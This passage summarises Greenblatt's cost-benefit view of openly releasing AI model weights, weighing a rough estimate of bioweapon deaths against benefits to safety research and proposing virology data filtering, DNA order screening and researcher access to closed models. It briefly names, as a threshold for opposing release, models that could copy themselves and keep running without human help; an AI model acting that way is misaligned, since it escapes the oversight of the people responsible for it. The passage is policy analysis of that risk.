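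Greenblatt describes open release as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and he doesn't campaign for it. But he argues that people worried about losing control of AI shouldn't campaign against it either, at this level of ability. He would probably oppose open release once models could substantially speed up AI research, perhaps by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or could copy themselves and keep running without human help. Models that accelerate research on new biological weapons would also strengthen the case against release.

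His estimate of 100,000 deaths is for all open models with this ability combined. If others have already published such models, one more release adds far fewer deaths, but it also adds less to safety research. Either way, he wants developers to filter virology out of the training data and push for much stricter screening of DNA orders. He guesses that the filtering might cut the risk by a factor of two or three. He adds that openness would matter less if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models. That would provide much of the same benefit without giving attackers the weights.
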